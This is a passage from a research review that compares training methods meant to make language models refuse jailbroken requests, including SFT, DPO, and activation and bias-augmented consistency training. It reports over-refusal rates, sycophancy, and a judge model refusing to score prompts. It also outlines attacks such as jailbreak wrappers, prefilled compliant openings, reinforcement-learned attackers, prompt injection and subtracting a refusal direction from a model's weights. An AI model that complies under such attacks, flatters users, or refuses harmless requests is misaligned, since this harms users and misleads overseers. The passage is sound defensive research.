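Li and colleagues write that SFT had the lower ASR on all four models, but in their figures DPO had the lower ASR on Mistral. Only Llama shows a clear gap. The two objectives differ by less than 4 points on the other three models, and the paper warns against relying on differences below 10. SFT had the lower ASR on Llama, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of harmless prompts, so the low ASR is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise harmful requests. A Llama model trained with SFT on normally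 spelled requests also refused 67.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, so the altered spelling in the training data did not cause these refusals.

DPO hardly changed Llama. ASR stayed between 34.0 and 44.5 per cent even with other random seeds and learning rates up to twenty times higher. On Mistral, four DPO runs that differed only in their random seed gave ASRs of 20, 22, 25 and 37 per cent, so a single run is a poor guide to DPO's effect. DPO also had less training data in some cases. Each preference pair required a successful attack on the model, and Qwen3-4B yielded only 438 pairs. Models that already resist attacks well therefore supply little data for further preference training.

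### When the model complies with almost everything

DPO has a different problem when the model hardly ever refuses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that refused only about 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests after general SFT. The team tried DPO three times, twice on an earlier generation of the model, and it failed each time. The first attempt used pairs from the harmful part of a public Portuguese dataset, the second used the model's own harmful answers, and the third used two public preference datasets, one with about 28,400 pairs.

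The second attempt produced the nearly perfect training metrics, which help explain more precisely why the model still did not refuse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reported reward of 0.85 for the refusals means that their log probability rose by 8.5 on average, making them about 5,000 times as likely. The harmful answers' log probability fell by about 1.8. Likelihood displacement was therefore not the problem, because the refusals became more likely. But if a refusal started with a probability of one in a hundred million, this increase would raise it to only one in 20,000, and the model would still almost never refuse.

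The reward margin reached 1.03, which the team calls perfect, but a margin has no upper limit, and at this value DPO still trains with about half its initial strength. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the refusal gained more probability than the harmful answer, had reached its maximum. A pair can count towards accuracy even if the refusal remains extremely unlikely. The SFT loss, by contrast, stays large while the refusal is unlikely.

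The project then used SFT on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general examples. The resulting model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 held-out harmful requests and 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones. A phrase-matching program counted the refusals and marked six of the harmful requests as failures. A manual check found that the model had actually complied with only one of the six.

The SFT examples were new and the first two DPO attempts used an older model, so the project did not compare the methods on equal terms. The team also did not apply DPO after the safety SFT. The results therefore do not show that SFT is better in general, but they do suggest that a model needs some ability to refuse before preference training can strengthen that ability, which is a reason to run SFT first.

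### Reasoned refusals followed by DPO

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) kept the usual two stages but changed what each one teaches. They suspected that chat models refuse by recognising surface features of a request. To test this, they disabled the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that seemed most important for reasoning. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 41 to 24 per cent, but 99.6 per cent of its answers in a safety test were still safe. This supports their suspicion, although a refusal that needs no reasoning may still be hard to bypass.

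The first stage is SFT on 20,000 examples, including 4,000 harmful requests with refusals. GPT-4o wrote a rationale for each example, so the model learns to explain why a request is harmful or harmless before answering it. In the second stage, the model writes five answers to each harmful jailbreak prompt from WildJailbreak. GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the two together. A less harmful and a more harmful answer form a pair if their overall scores differ by more than 0.5.

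About 15 per cent of the failures after the first stage combined sound reasoning with a harmful answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. The second-stage loss therefore treats the reasoning and the final answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\,r} + w_a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\,a}, \qquad w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}, \quad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\,r}$ is the DPO loss on the reasoning tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\,a}$ is the DPO loss on the final-answer tokens. The number $d_r$ is the difference in harmfulness between the two passages of reasoning in the pair, and $d_a$ is the difference in harmfulness between the two final answers. If the reasoning differs by 0.2 and the final answers by 0.6, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

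Each part also has its own logistic function, so its training signal fades separately, whereas in standard DPO a large gap between the final answers would also weaken training on the reasoning. If the response that is less harmful overall contains the more harmful reasoning, $w_r$ becomes negative. Training then correctly favours the reasoning in the other response, but a DPO loss with a negative weight has no lower bound.

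The weights also depend on a judge whose scores for reasoning are unstable. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, the old and new scores correlated at 0.91 for final answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

The team started from base models without safety training and tested them on SORRY-Bench, using the plain requests and 20 kinds of rewording. The table gives the average ASR:

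| Model | SFT on plain refusals | The same, then DPO | SFT on reasoned refusals | The same, then Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

The two SFT stages used the same mix of general and safety examples, so the rationales probably account for most of the difference between them. The difference was large on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and modest on the other two models. Preference training after plain SFT also lowered ASR considerably on all four models, which is the clearest evidence here for two-stage training.

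The two DPO columns are harder to compare because the baseline used older public preference data, while Alignment-Weighted DPO used the model's own answers to jailbreak prompts. Hu and colleagues compared standard and weighted DPO on identical pairs in one test, with Llama-3.1-8B. Standard DPO had an average ASR of 1.83 per cent and the weighted version 0.81 per cent. About four fifths of that difference came from the four tests with encoded prompts. Standard DPO on these pairs did slightly worse than the ordinary two-stage baseline, which had an average ASR of 1.00 per cent. On this model, reasoned refusals and new pairs improved on that baseline only when the team added the weights.

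Training on reasons seems to help even when the model does not write them out. In one attack, the team added a marker to the prompt to make Llama-3.2-3B skip its reasoning, and the average attack success rate rose only from 0.58 to 0.76 per cent.

The effect on helpfulness is less clear. Hu and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 51.6 to 48.5 per cent in the second stage. They report a large advantage over standard DPO for Mistral, but the DPO average and spread for Mistral are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, which may be a copying error. MMLU does not test whether a model refuses harmless requests. Since every preference pair came from a harmful prompt, the very low ASRs could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse.

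### How much data, and whose answers

For SFT on refusals, the amount of data can matter more than the choice of objective. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.4 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts after training on 200 examples, 23.6 per cent after 500 and 66.8 per cent after 1,000. With 200 examples, SFT gave an ASR of 29.5 per cent, which was lower than DPO's with 1,000 examples, and over-refusal was almost the same. The paper favours DPO when over-refusal may rise by at most 5 points, but this smaller SFT run also meets that limit. At 1,000 examples each, SFT had changed the model greatly and DPO had barely changed it, so the comparison partly reflects how much each model changed rather than which objective was used.

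DPO can need more data than that. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the preference data more thoroughly than the other studies, but did not train a model with SFT for comparison. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with 20 styles of jailbreak. They used separate topics and styles for training and testing, and judged responses with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. DPO lowered ASR by 10 to 30 percentage points on two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, although Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving steadily beyond that.

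The number of training pairs mattered more than their variety. With the number of pairs fixed, increasing the topics from one to six, or the jailbreak styles from one to twelve, made no consistent difference. This may not hold for very different attacks, because all the styles were ready-made templates or rewordings, and variants of one method, ReNeLLM, appeared in both the training and the test set.

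Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that their largest training runs would cost about \$3 for the small models and \$20 for the large ones at cloud prices, excluding answer generation and testing. Over the whole project, 270 training runs took about 45 hours, while the safety evaluations took more than 1,000 hours.

More data also made some models refuse needlessly more often. Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse far more harmless OR-Bench prompts after about 2,000 pairs, and its refusal rate passed 20 per cent at close to 4,000. In a separate test with much larger and less carefully checked datasets, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 per cent of OR-Bench prompts and 70 per cent of the benchmark's hard subset after 50,000 examples. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable with up to 100,000. The team counted refusals by matching phrases, so these rates are approximate.

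The source of the answers matters for both objectives, but in different ways. Before the comparison described above, Li and colleagues tried SFT on 30,000 preferred answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the models refused only 8 to 17 per cent of harmful prompts. Many of these answers partly complied and were merely less harmful than the alternative. This supports the suspicion in *WildTeaming at Scale* that preference data can be poor data for SFT. Using identical data for both objectives can therefore put SFT at a disadvantage.

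For DPO, the question is whether the pairs must come from the model in training. Hu and colleagues built pairs from the answers of Llama-2-7B and used them to train three other models:

| Model | ASR with pairs from its own answers | ASR with pairs from Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58% | 1.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81% | 1.69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91% | 3.05% |

Borrowed pairs worked somewhat less well than a model's own pairs, but still much better than the SFT stage alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, the small difference may be due to the learning rate, which the team set higher than for the other models when it trained on its own pairs. At the lower rate, its own pairs gave an ASR of 1.85 per cent, the same as borrowed pairs.

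Raising the rate further, to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, increased its ASR to 6.9 per cent and reduced its MMLU score to about chance, so a poorly chosen learning rate can matter more than the source of the pairs. The Manacá model learned nothing useful from its own answers, which shows that on-policy pairs are not sufficient either.

The studies also give opposite advice about general data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed ordinary preference pairs into the safety data in several proportions. ASR was higher with every mixture, and they recommend leaving such data out. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that general data can reduce over-refusal in SFT. The team kept the number of refusals fixed and raised the share of general data in steps from 10 to 60 per cent. Over-refusal fell from 32.4 per cent to 5.9 per cent when half the mix was general, then rose to 11.8 per cent when the share reached 60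 per cent. The model refused all 16 harmful requests with up to 30 per cent general data, and 14 or 15 with more.

These results are compatible if general data make a model less inclined to refuse any request, harmful or harmless. The Egida experiment measured the mixtures only by their ASR, so it could detect a rise in successful attacks but not a drop in over-refusal. The Manacá figures are rough, however. The over-refusal test had 34 prompts, so the rise at the end represents only two answers. Adding general data also made each training run longer, which could have affected the results.

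### Different starting models, attacks and judges

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that a model's family predicted the effect of DPO better than its size did. After training on only 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is about nine times as large. They found nothing in the developers' reports to explain this. Their comparison between sizes is less reliable, because they trained the large models at ten times the learning rate of the small ones.

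Earlier safety training also affects the outcome. When Hu and colleagues applied their method to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained to refuse, average ASR fell from 7.2 to 2.9 per cent. Starting from the base version, they reached 0.8 per cent. The chat version's remaining weakness was mostly to requests in other languages, where ASR was still 9 per cent. However, the chat version scored 7 points higher than the base version on MMLU.

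Llama-3.1-8B is also where the studies disagree most. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that it responded quickly to DPO, while Li and colleagues found almost no effect. The number of pairs is unlikely to explain this, because when Li and colleagues enlarged their set to 1,572 pairs, ASR averaged 35.8 per cent, barely below the original 37.0. But the attacks were very different. Egida's test applied fixed templates to each request, whereas the attack Li and colleagues used could try 200 altered versions and needed only one to succeed. If each attempt independently had a 0.2 per cent chance of success, about a third of prompts would eventually yield a harmful answer, so a model could look nearly safe in Egida's test and quite vulnerable in the other.

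The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues had three language models judge the same 50 answers from a DPO-trained Llama, and the resulting ASRs were 24, 32 and 42 per cent. For the SFT model, they ranged from 6 to 14 per cent, so every judge gave it a lower ASR than the DPO model. It was unclear whether DPO had helped, because each judge gave the DPO model a somewhat lower ASR than the original model, but a majority vote among them gave it a slightly higher one, 36 per cent against the original's 32.

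A judge may also refuse to give a score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that Claude, the judge in one of its tests, refused to score two of six safety prompts, whatever the tested model wrote. The API returned these refusals as normal responses rather than errors, so the evaluation software left them out of the average without a warning. The team found the same omission in eight earlier sets of results. The main refusal rates were unaffected because they did not come from this judge.

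The same fault could badly distort an ASR. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks succeed, but the judge declines to score 10 of the successful ones because the content is too dangerous. The reported ASR would be 10 out of 90, or 11 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. The Manacá team therefore recommends reporting how often the judge refused for each prompt.

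## Training for the same answer with and without jailbreak text

Consistency training pairs a plain prompt $x$, which contains just the request, with a wrapped prompt $\tilde{x}$, the same request surrounded by jailbreak text. A model that complies with $\tilde{x}$ can often already refuse $x$ correctly, so training only has to teach it to give the same refusal to $\tilde{x}$.

Irpan and colleagues argue that having the model write its own refusals just before training starts also avoids a problem they call staleness. A fixed set of refusals becomes outdated when the developer changes the rules on what to refuse, and it can make a new model worse if an older, weaker model wrote it.

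### Three losses from one pair of prompts

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is SFT on the wrapped prompt, with the model's own answer to the plain prompt as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big], \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training. Chua and colleagues devised BCT in 2024 to reduce biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In that case the added text is a remark like "I think the answer is B".

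Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the model's internal state. At each layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. ACT penalises the squared distance between these vectors on the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|\mathbf{h}_{\theta}^{\ell,t}(\tilde{x}) - \mathbf{h}_{\theta_0}^{\ell,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

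Here $\mathbf{h}^{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The vectors for the plain prompt come from the frozen original model, so training can only move the wrapped prompt's vectors towards them. The loss does not use any answers.

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens in the ending that the prompts $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ share. Training became unstable when ACT matched all positions. If the jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending shrinks to little more than the markers that close the user's turn, so ACT has fewer positions to match.

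A test without training suggested that matching internal states could help. The team copied the plain prompt's vectors into Gemma 2 2B while it processed a prompt containing a user's wrong opinion. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without the copying. Copying the vectors at a single layer reached only 65 per cent, which is why ACT covers all layers.

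Like BCT, DPO on the same material trains on the wrapped prompt. The preferred answer $y_w$ is BCT's target, and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ is the model's answer to the wrapped prompt. DPO therefore raises the probability of the same refusal as BCT and lowers that of the harmful answer that the jailbreak produced. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in wrapped form, so every pair consisted of a refusal and a harmful answer. This rules out the pairs of two refusals that caused so much damage in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

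### Adding preference, supervised and consistency terms

A loss with all three kinds of pressure has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\, \tilde{x}, y_w, y_l) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid \tilde{x})\big] + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(\theta;\, x, \tilde{x}),$$

where $\mu$ is the weight of the consistency term. If $y_w$ is the model's own answer to the plain prompt, the second term is already the BCT loss. Choosing BCT for the third term as well would merely increase $\lambda$. The third term adds something new if it constrains the internal states, as ACT does, or if the supervised term uses different answers, such as refusals written by people.

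DPO and the supervised term change the probabilities of particular answers, and the supervised term still counteracts likelihood displacement. ACT instead applies to the prompt, before the answer begins, so it does not stop the probability of a particular wording from falling.

Nobody has yet shown what each term in such a sum contributes. None of the main experiments by Irpan and colleagues or in the three 2026 studies discussed below uses all three terms together, so none includes a controlled ablation, which would remove one term at a time and keep everything else the same. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, propose adding ACT to preference optimisation as future work and leave open whether the two would help or hinder each other.

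Irpan and colleagues combined ACT with BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined model had an average attack success rate of 6.6 per cent and answered 75.7 per cent of harmless prompts, about the same as with BCT alone (5.7 and 75.5 per cent). They gave each loss the weight that had worked best on its own, which was 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT. The BCT gradient may therefore have been so much larger that ACT had little effect. The same could happen to a small consistency term added to a preference loss, so a fair test would need to tune the weights together.

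### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For the main comparison, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each one in several ways, including role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests that hid the harmful one. Filtering left between 830 and 1,330 examples for each model, and BCT trained each model with one pass over its examples.

The researchers measured ASR on two sets of prompts. ClearHarm, a collection of plainly harmful requests, came to 1,068 prompts after they added jailbreaks. They also used 2,040 prompts from WildGuardTest, including jailbreak attempts labelled by people. Some of the jailbreak styles had also appeared in training. They measured helpfulness by counting how many harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak the model answered. Each cell below shows the average ASR, then the average share of harmless prompts answered.

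| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% / 82.5% | 19.4% / 81.6% | 9.5% / 79.8% | 11.8% / 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% / 83.9% | 19.1% / 85.4% | 10.5% / 81.3% | 7.6% / 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 93.8% | 57.8% / 94.8% | 27.0% / 89.2% | 22.2% / 88.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 95.1% | 47.5% / 97.1% | 14.7% / 91.2% | 9.9% / 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 93.8% | 38.1% / 88.3% | 5.7% / 75.5% | 5.8% / 73.8% |

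BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. On ClearHarm, it cut the attack success rate against Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. ACT barely affected the helpfulness of the Gemma models, and three of them answered slightly more harmless prompts than before.

DPO's attack success rate was as low as BCT's or lower on four of the five models, but DPO answered fewer harmless prompts on all five. The paper describes this as a higher penalty to helpfulness, but the difference is large only on Gemma 3 27B, at 10 points. On Flash, the two methods are nearly tied on average because DPO answered more of the XSTest prompts (83.7 against 77.9 per cent) but fewer of the WildJailbreak ones (63.8 against 73.1 per cent).

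These helpfulness figures come from only 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts. Each of the two differences on Flash is ten prompts or fewer, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for BCT's average is 66.5 to 83.8 per cent. The judge, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded only whether the model had refused, so a poor answer counted as much as a good one. When the researchers labelled a sample of difficult cases themselves, their labels matched the judge's on 91 per cent of safety decisions but only 79 per cent of those about harmless prompts.

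The comparison also depends on how the team selected the models. They trained each method with several learning rates and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean of its validation scores for safety on HarmBench and helpfulness on OR-Bench. The harmonic mean is high only when both scores are high, but it doesn't limit how many harmless requests a model may refuse. Some of the other BCT runs on Flash lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. A developer with a strict limit on needless refusals might have picked one of those, which could have changed the ranking of the methods.

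The experiment gives only mixed support for having the model write its own answers. The team also ran SFT on refusals from the previous generation of models. On Flash, this gave an ASR of 12.6 per cent, and the model answered 85.1 per cent of harmless prompts. The harmonic mean of the average shares of attacks resisted and harmless prompts answered is 86 for the older model's answers, 84 for BCT, 83 for DPO and 73 for ACT. On three models, training on the older answers gave MMLU scores 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than BCT. In the sycophancy experiments, where the old answers came from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they reduced Flash's MMLU accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. Answers from a slightly older model may be good enough for teaching refusals.

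### Reasoning models and attackers that adapt

The jailbreaks in that comparison did not adapt to the trained models. Shah and colleagues tested BCT and ACT against an attacker that learns, and the ranking of the two methods mostly reversed. They used five models that write out long reasoning before answering: two sizes of Qwen3, Gemma-4-E4B, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning. They trained each model on about 100 pairs of a HarmBench request and a rewritten version, and on 100 harmless prompts.

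The harmless prompts had their own term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}.$$

Both parts use the same method, BCT or ACT, but in the second part the "wrapped" prompt is identical to the plain one. This trains the model to keep treating harmless prompts as it did before. The team found that this restored some of the lost ability, especially with BCT.

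ACT reduced ASR on fixed jailbreaks to 4 per cent or less on four of the five models. BCT did about as well on some models and slightly worse on others. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished defence. These attackers succeeded almost every time against the untrained models and almost never against three of the ACT models. BCT was much less reliable against them, although the two methods were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B. Both methods stayed within a few points of the original models on MMLU, with ACT slightly behind. MMLU does not measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

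A likely reason for the reversal is the length of the training answers. BCT trains a reasoning model to imitate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning along with the refusal. ACT trains only on the ending that the two prompts share, here about six tokens of chat formatting just before the model starts to write. Shah and colleagues tested this difference by giving each trained model a chain of reasoning that had led the original model to comply. The BCT models often complied, while the ACT models still refused. BCT seems to tie the refusal to a particular line of reasoning, so replacing the reasoning can remove the refusal.

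ACT also changes the model in a fairly simple way. The team averaged the difference between the trained and original models' internal states at those final tokens to get one direction per layer. Adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply with them again. At moderate strength, the model with the added direction refused almost no harmless prompts, but at the highest strength it refused about 21 per cent. An attacker who controls the model's weights could presumably subtract the direction too, and the paper lists attacks with access to the model's gradients among those that may succeed.

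Results in the same paper suggest that fixed attacks can be a misleading way to rank defences. In experiments on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has been asked to process, BCT protected GPT-OSS-20B better than ACT against one set of fixed attacks, with an ASR of 4.4 per cent compared with 29.6 per cent for ACT. Under the learned attacker, ACT did better, with an ASR of 37.0 per cent compared with 57.4 per cent for BCT.

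### On-policy consistency training

BCT stores one answer per prompt before training and imitates it from then on. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, suspected that this teaches a model the surface form of the stored answers. In their method, the model in training writes a new answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain prompt and scores each token of that answer:

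$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Training makes a token less likely if $\delta_t$ is positive and more likely if it is negative. Suppose the jailbroken model starts its answer with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy, which sees the bare request, gives 0.001. Then $\delta_t = \ln(0.6/0.001) \approx 6.4$, so training strongly pushes the model away from "Sure". If the model instead starts with "I", to which it gives a probability of 0.3 and the copy gives 0.9, then $\delta_t = \ln(0.3/0.9) \approx -1.1$ and training makes "I" more likely. The sum of these terms, averaged over many sampled answers, is the KL divergence of the trained model from the frozen copy.

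The method therefore makes the model's own harmful answers less likely, as DPO does, but doesn't need a stored preference pair. The sum of $\delta_t$ over an answer is also the log ratio from E-DPO, with the plain prompt in place of the added safety instruction.

The formula also suggests that training may act mostly on the opening of the answer. The frozen copy reads the earlier tokens of the answer as well as the prompt. If the model has already written "Sure, here is", a copy whose own safety training covers only the first few tokens may also assign a high probability to harmful text. The two probabilities would then be similar and $\delta_t$ close to zero. The jailbreak tests did not include prefilling, which would have exposed this weakness.

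Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests, each with a rewritten version made by the PAIR attack, and tested them on other requests. For the adaptive attacker, they trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with reinforcement learning against each defended model in turn. It had eight sessions of five attempts at each of 83 test requests, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked. The last three columns give accuracy on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and prompts with precise instructions about the answer's form (IFEval).

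| Model | Training | ASR, fixed | ASR, adaptive | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
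| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, so only the adaptive attacker separated them. On the two Qwen models, on-policy training was clearly more robust. (The paper's abstract and discussion give other figures for BCT under this attack, though on-policy training comes out ahead in all of them.)

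After BCT, GPT-OSS-20B scored only 3.5 on GPQA, where random guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent. This means the model hardly ever gave a usable answer, so BCT was not a useful defence here. Han and colleagues attribute the model's low usefulness to needless refusals.

On-policy training did less damage, but still more than the word "minimal" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, where it scored about as badly as the BCT model. All three models also became worse at following precise instructions.

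The comparison may exaggerate BCT's faults. The BCT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the on-policy runs and made five to nine passes over a single stored answer per prompt. Irpan and colleagues trained with BCT for one pass over about ten times as many examples. When Shah and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with BCT on about the same number of harmful pairs but added harmless prompts, the model's MMLU score stayed within a few points of the original. MMLU is easier than GPQA, but a model that had stopped answering would have failed it too. The collapse therefore probably came from the training settings or the missing harmless data.

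On-policy training also takes longer, because the model writes new answers at each step. Training the three jailbreak defences took about 16 hours with this method and about 20 minutes with BCT, on partly different hardware. The paper does not compare the method with DPO, and no experiment has compared it with ACT under the same attacker. The evidence that BCT fails under adaptive attack comes largely from one group. Avidan Shah and Rico Angell worked on both this paper and the one on reasoning models, and the two papers use similar data and attackers.

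### Matching other parts of the network

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, asked which part of a model should be made consistent. Besides BCT and ACT, they tested two new losses on the internal components that feed the residual stream: the attention heads, and the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. Averaged over layers and shared tokens, the losses are

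$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\big[1 - \cos(\tilde{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell,t},\, \mathbf{m}^{\ell,t})\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell,a}\big[\text{JSD}(A^{\ell,a,t} \,\|\, \tilde{A}^{\ell,a,t})\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the vector of activations inside an MLP layer, and $A$ is the set of weights that attention head $a$ gives to the earlier tokens. A tilde marks the value for the wrapped prompt. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and has an upper limit.

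The jailbreak experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and two Qwen3 models. On average, matching attention reduced jailbreaks the most, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. So there is no good evidence yet that the new losses defend better than ACT against ordinary jailbreaks.

Prefilling produced a much sharper difference. The team paired harmful prompts with compliant opening words and measured how far those words raised the rate of compliance above its level without them, so lower is better:

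| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| ACT | 50% | 80% |
| Matching attention | 46% | 36% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |
| BCT with matching of MLP activations | 0% | 0% |

The internal methods could not work here because a language model processes text from left to right, so its internal states on the prompt cannot depend on later words. Those states are therefore identical with and without the compliant opening. The loss starts at zero, and training has nothing to correct.

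The team's version of BCT instead trains the model, at every token position in the opening, to predict the first token it would have written with no opening supplied. For a harmful request, that token is usually the start of a refusal. Decoupled Refusal Training has a similar term, which trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position. The loss also includes SFT on separate refusals with a weight of 0.1, so this defence already combines a supervised term and a consistency term. The team tested it on 50 prompts per model but did not test the two terms separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

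ACT failed in this test but succeeded when Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning, because the training data differed. Their ACT models had trained on rewritten requests, which do change the internal states, and had learned to refuse before any reasoning began. Similarly, Gautam and colleagues found that matching MLP activations on sycophancy data alone reduced the effect of prefilling on Gemma-3-27B from 52 to 34 points on another set of prompts. An internal method can therefore give some protection against prefilling if it trains on prompts whose wrapping comes before the answer.

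The prefill training reduced Llama's general ability more with ACT than with BCT. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 59.4 per cent to 50.6 with ACT and to 58.6 with BCT. These numbers do not fit the claim in the main text that every model stayed within 0.02 per cent of its original score.

Another inconsistency affects the paper's claim that consistency training for one problem can worsen another. The team used BCT to keep Gemma-3-27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, and its ClearHarm score rose from 0.49 to 0.87. The paper labels this score attack success in one table and refusals in another, so it is unclear whether the training made the model much less safe or much safer. BCT on jailbreak data moved the score only from 0.49 to 0.51. Irpan and colleagues had reduced ClearHarm ASR on the same model from 76.4 to 11.0 per cent, though they added their own jailbreaks to the requests.

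The two teams agree that BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart even as the answers became more alike. Gautam and colleagues found that the three internal methods shift the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifts it in a different direction. Combining BCT with an internal method did not help, even though these differences suggest the two could complement each other. Gautam and colleagues got negative results when they alternated between methods during training or ran one after the other, and adding ACT to BCT also gave no gain on Flash.

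### When the plain answer is wrong or the context matters

All these methods need a model that already handles the plain prompt well. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani, who found that such training can reinforce misalignment a model already has. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering their data, but the filter also removes the requests the model handles worst. A developer would need SFT or preference pairs with refusals from another source to cover those requests. This is a practical reason to keep separate supervised data in a combined loss.

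Consistency training also assumes that the added text is irrelevant, which is not always true. A request for a fake bank email may be reasonable from someone preparing a fraud-awareness course. A question about which cleaning products react with each other is ordinary unless the user adds that they want to make a flatmate ill. A model that has learned to ignore the surrounding text would wrongly refuse the first request and answer the second. Irpan and colleagues raise this risk and say their tests for it were not exhaustive.

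In tests by Han and colleagues, Qwen3-4B did almost as well on science and mathematics after BCT as before, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 84.3 to 45.3 per cent. The model may have learned to ignore such instructions because they are often short additions to a longer request, as jailbreak text can be. Needless refusals could also have lowered the score, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations.

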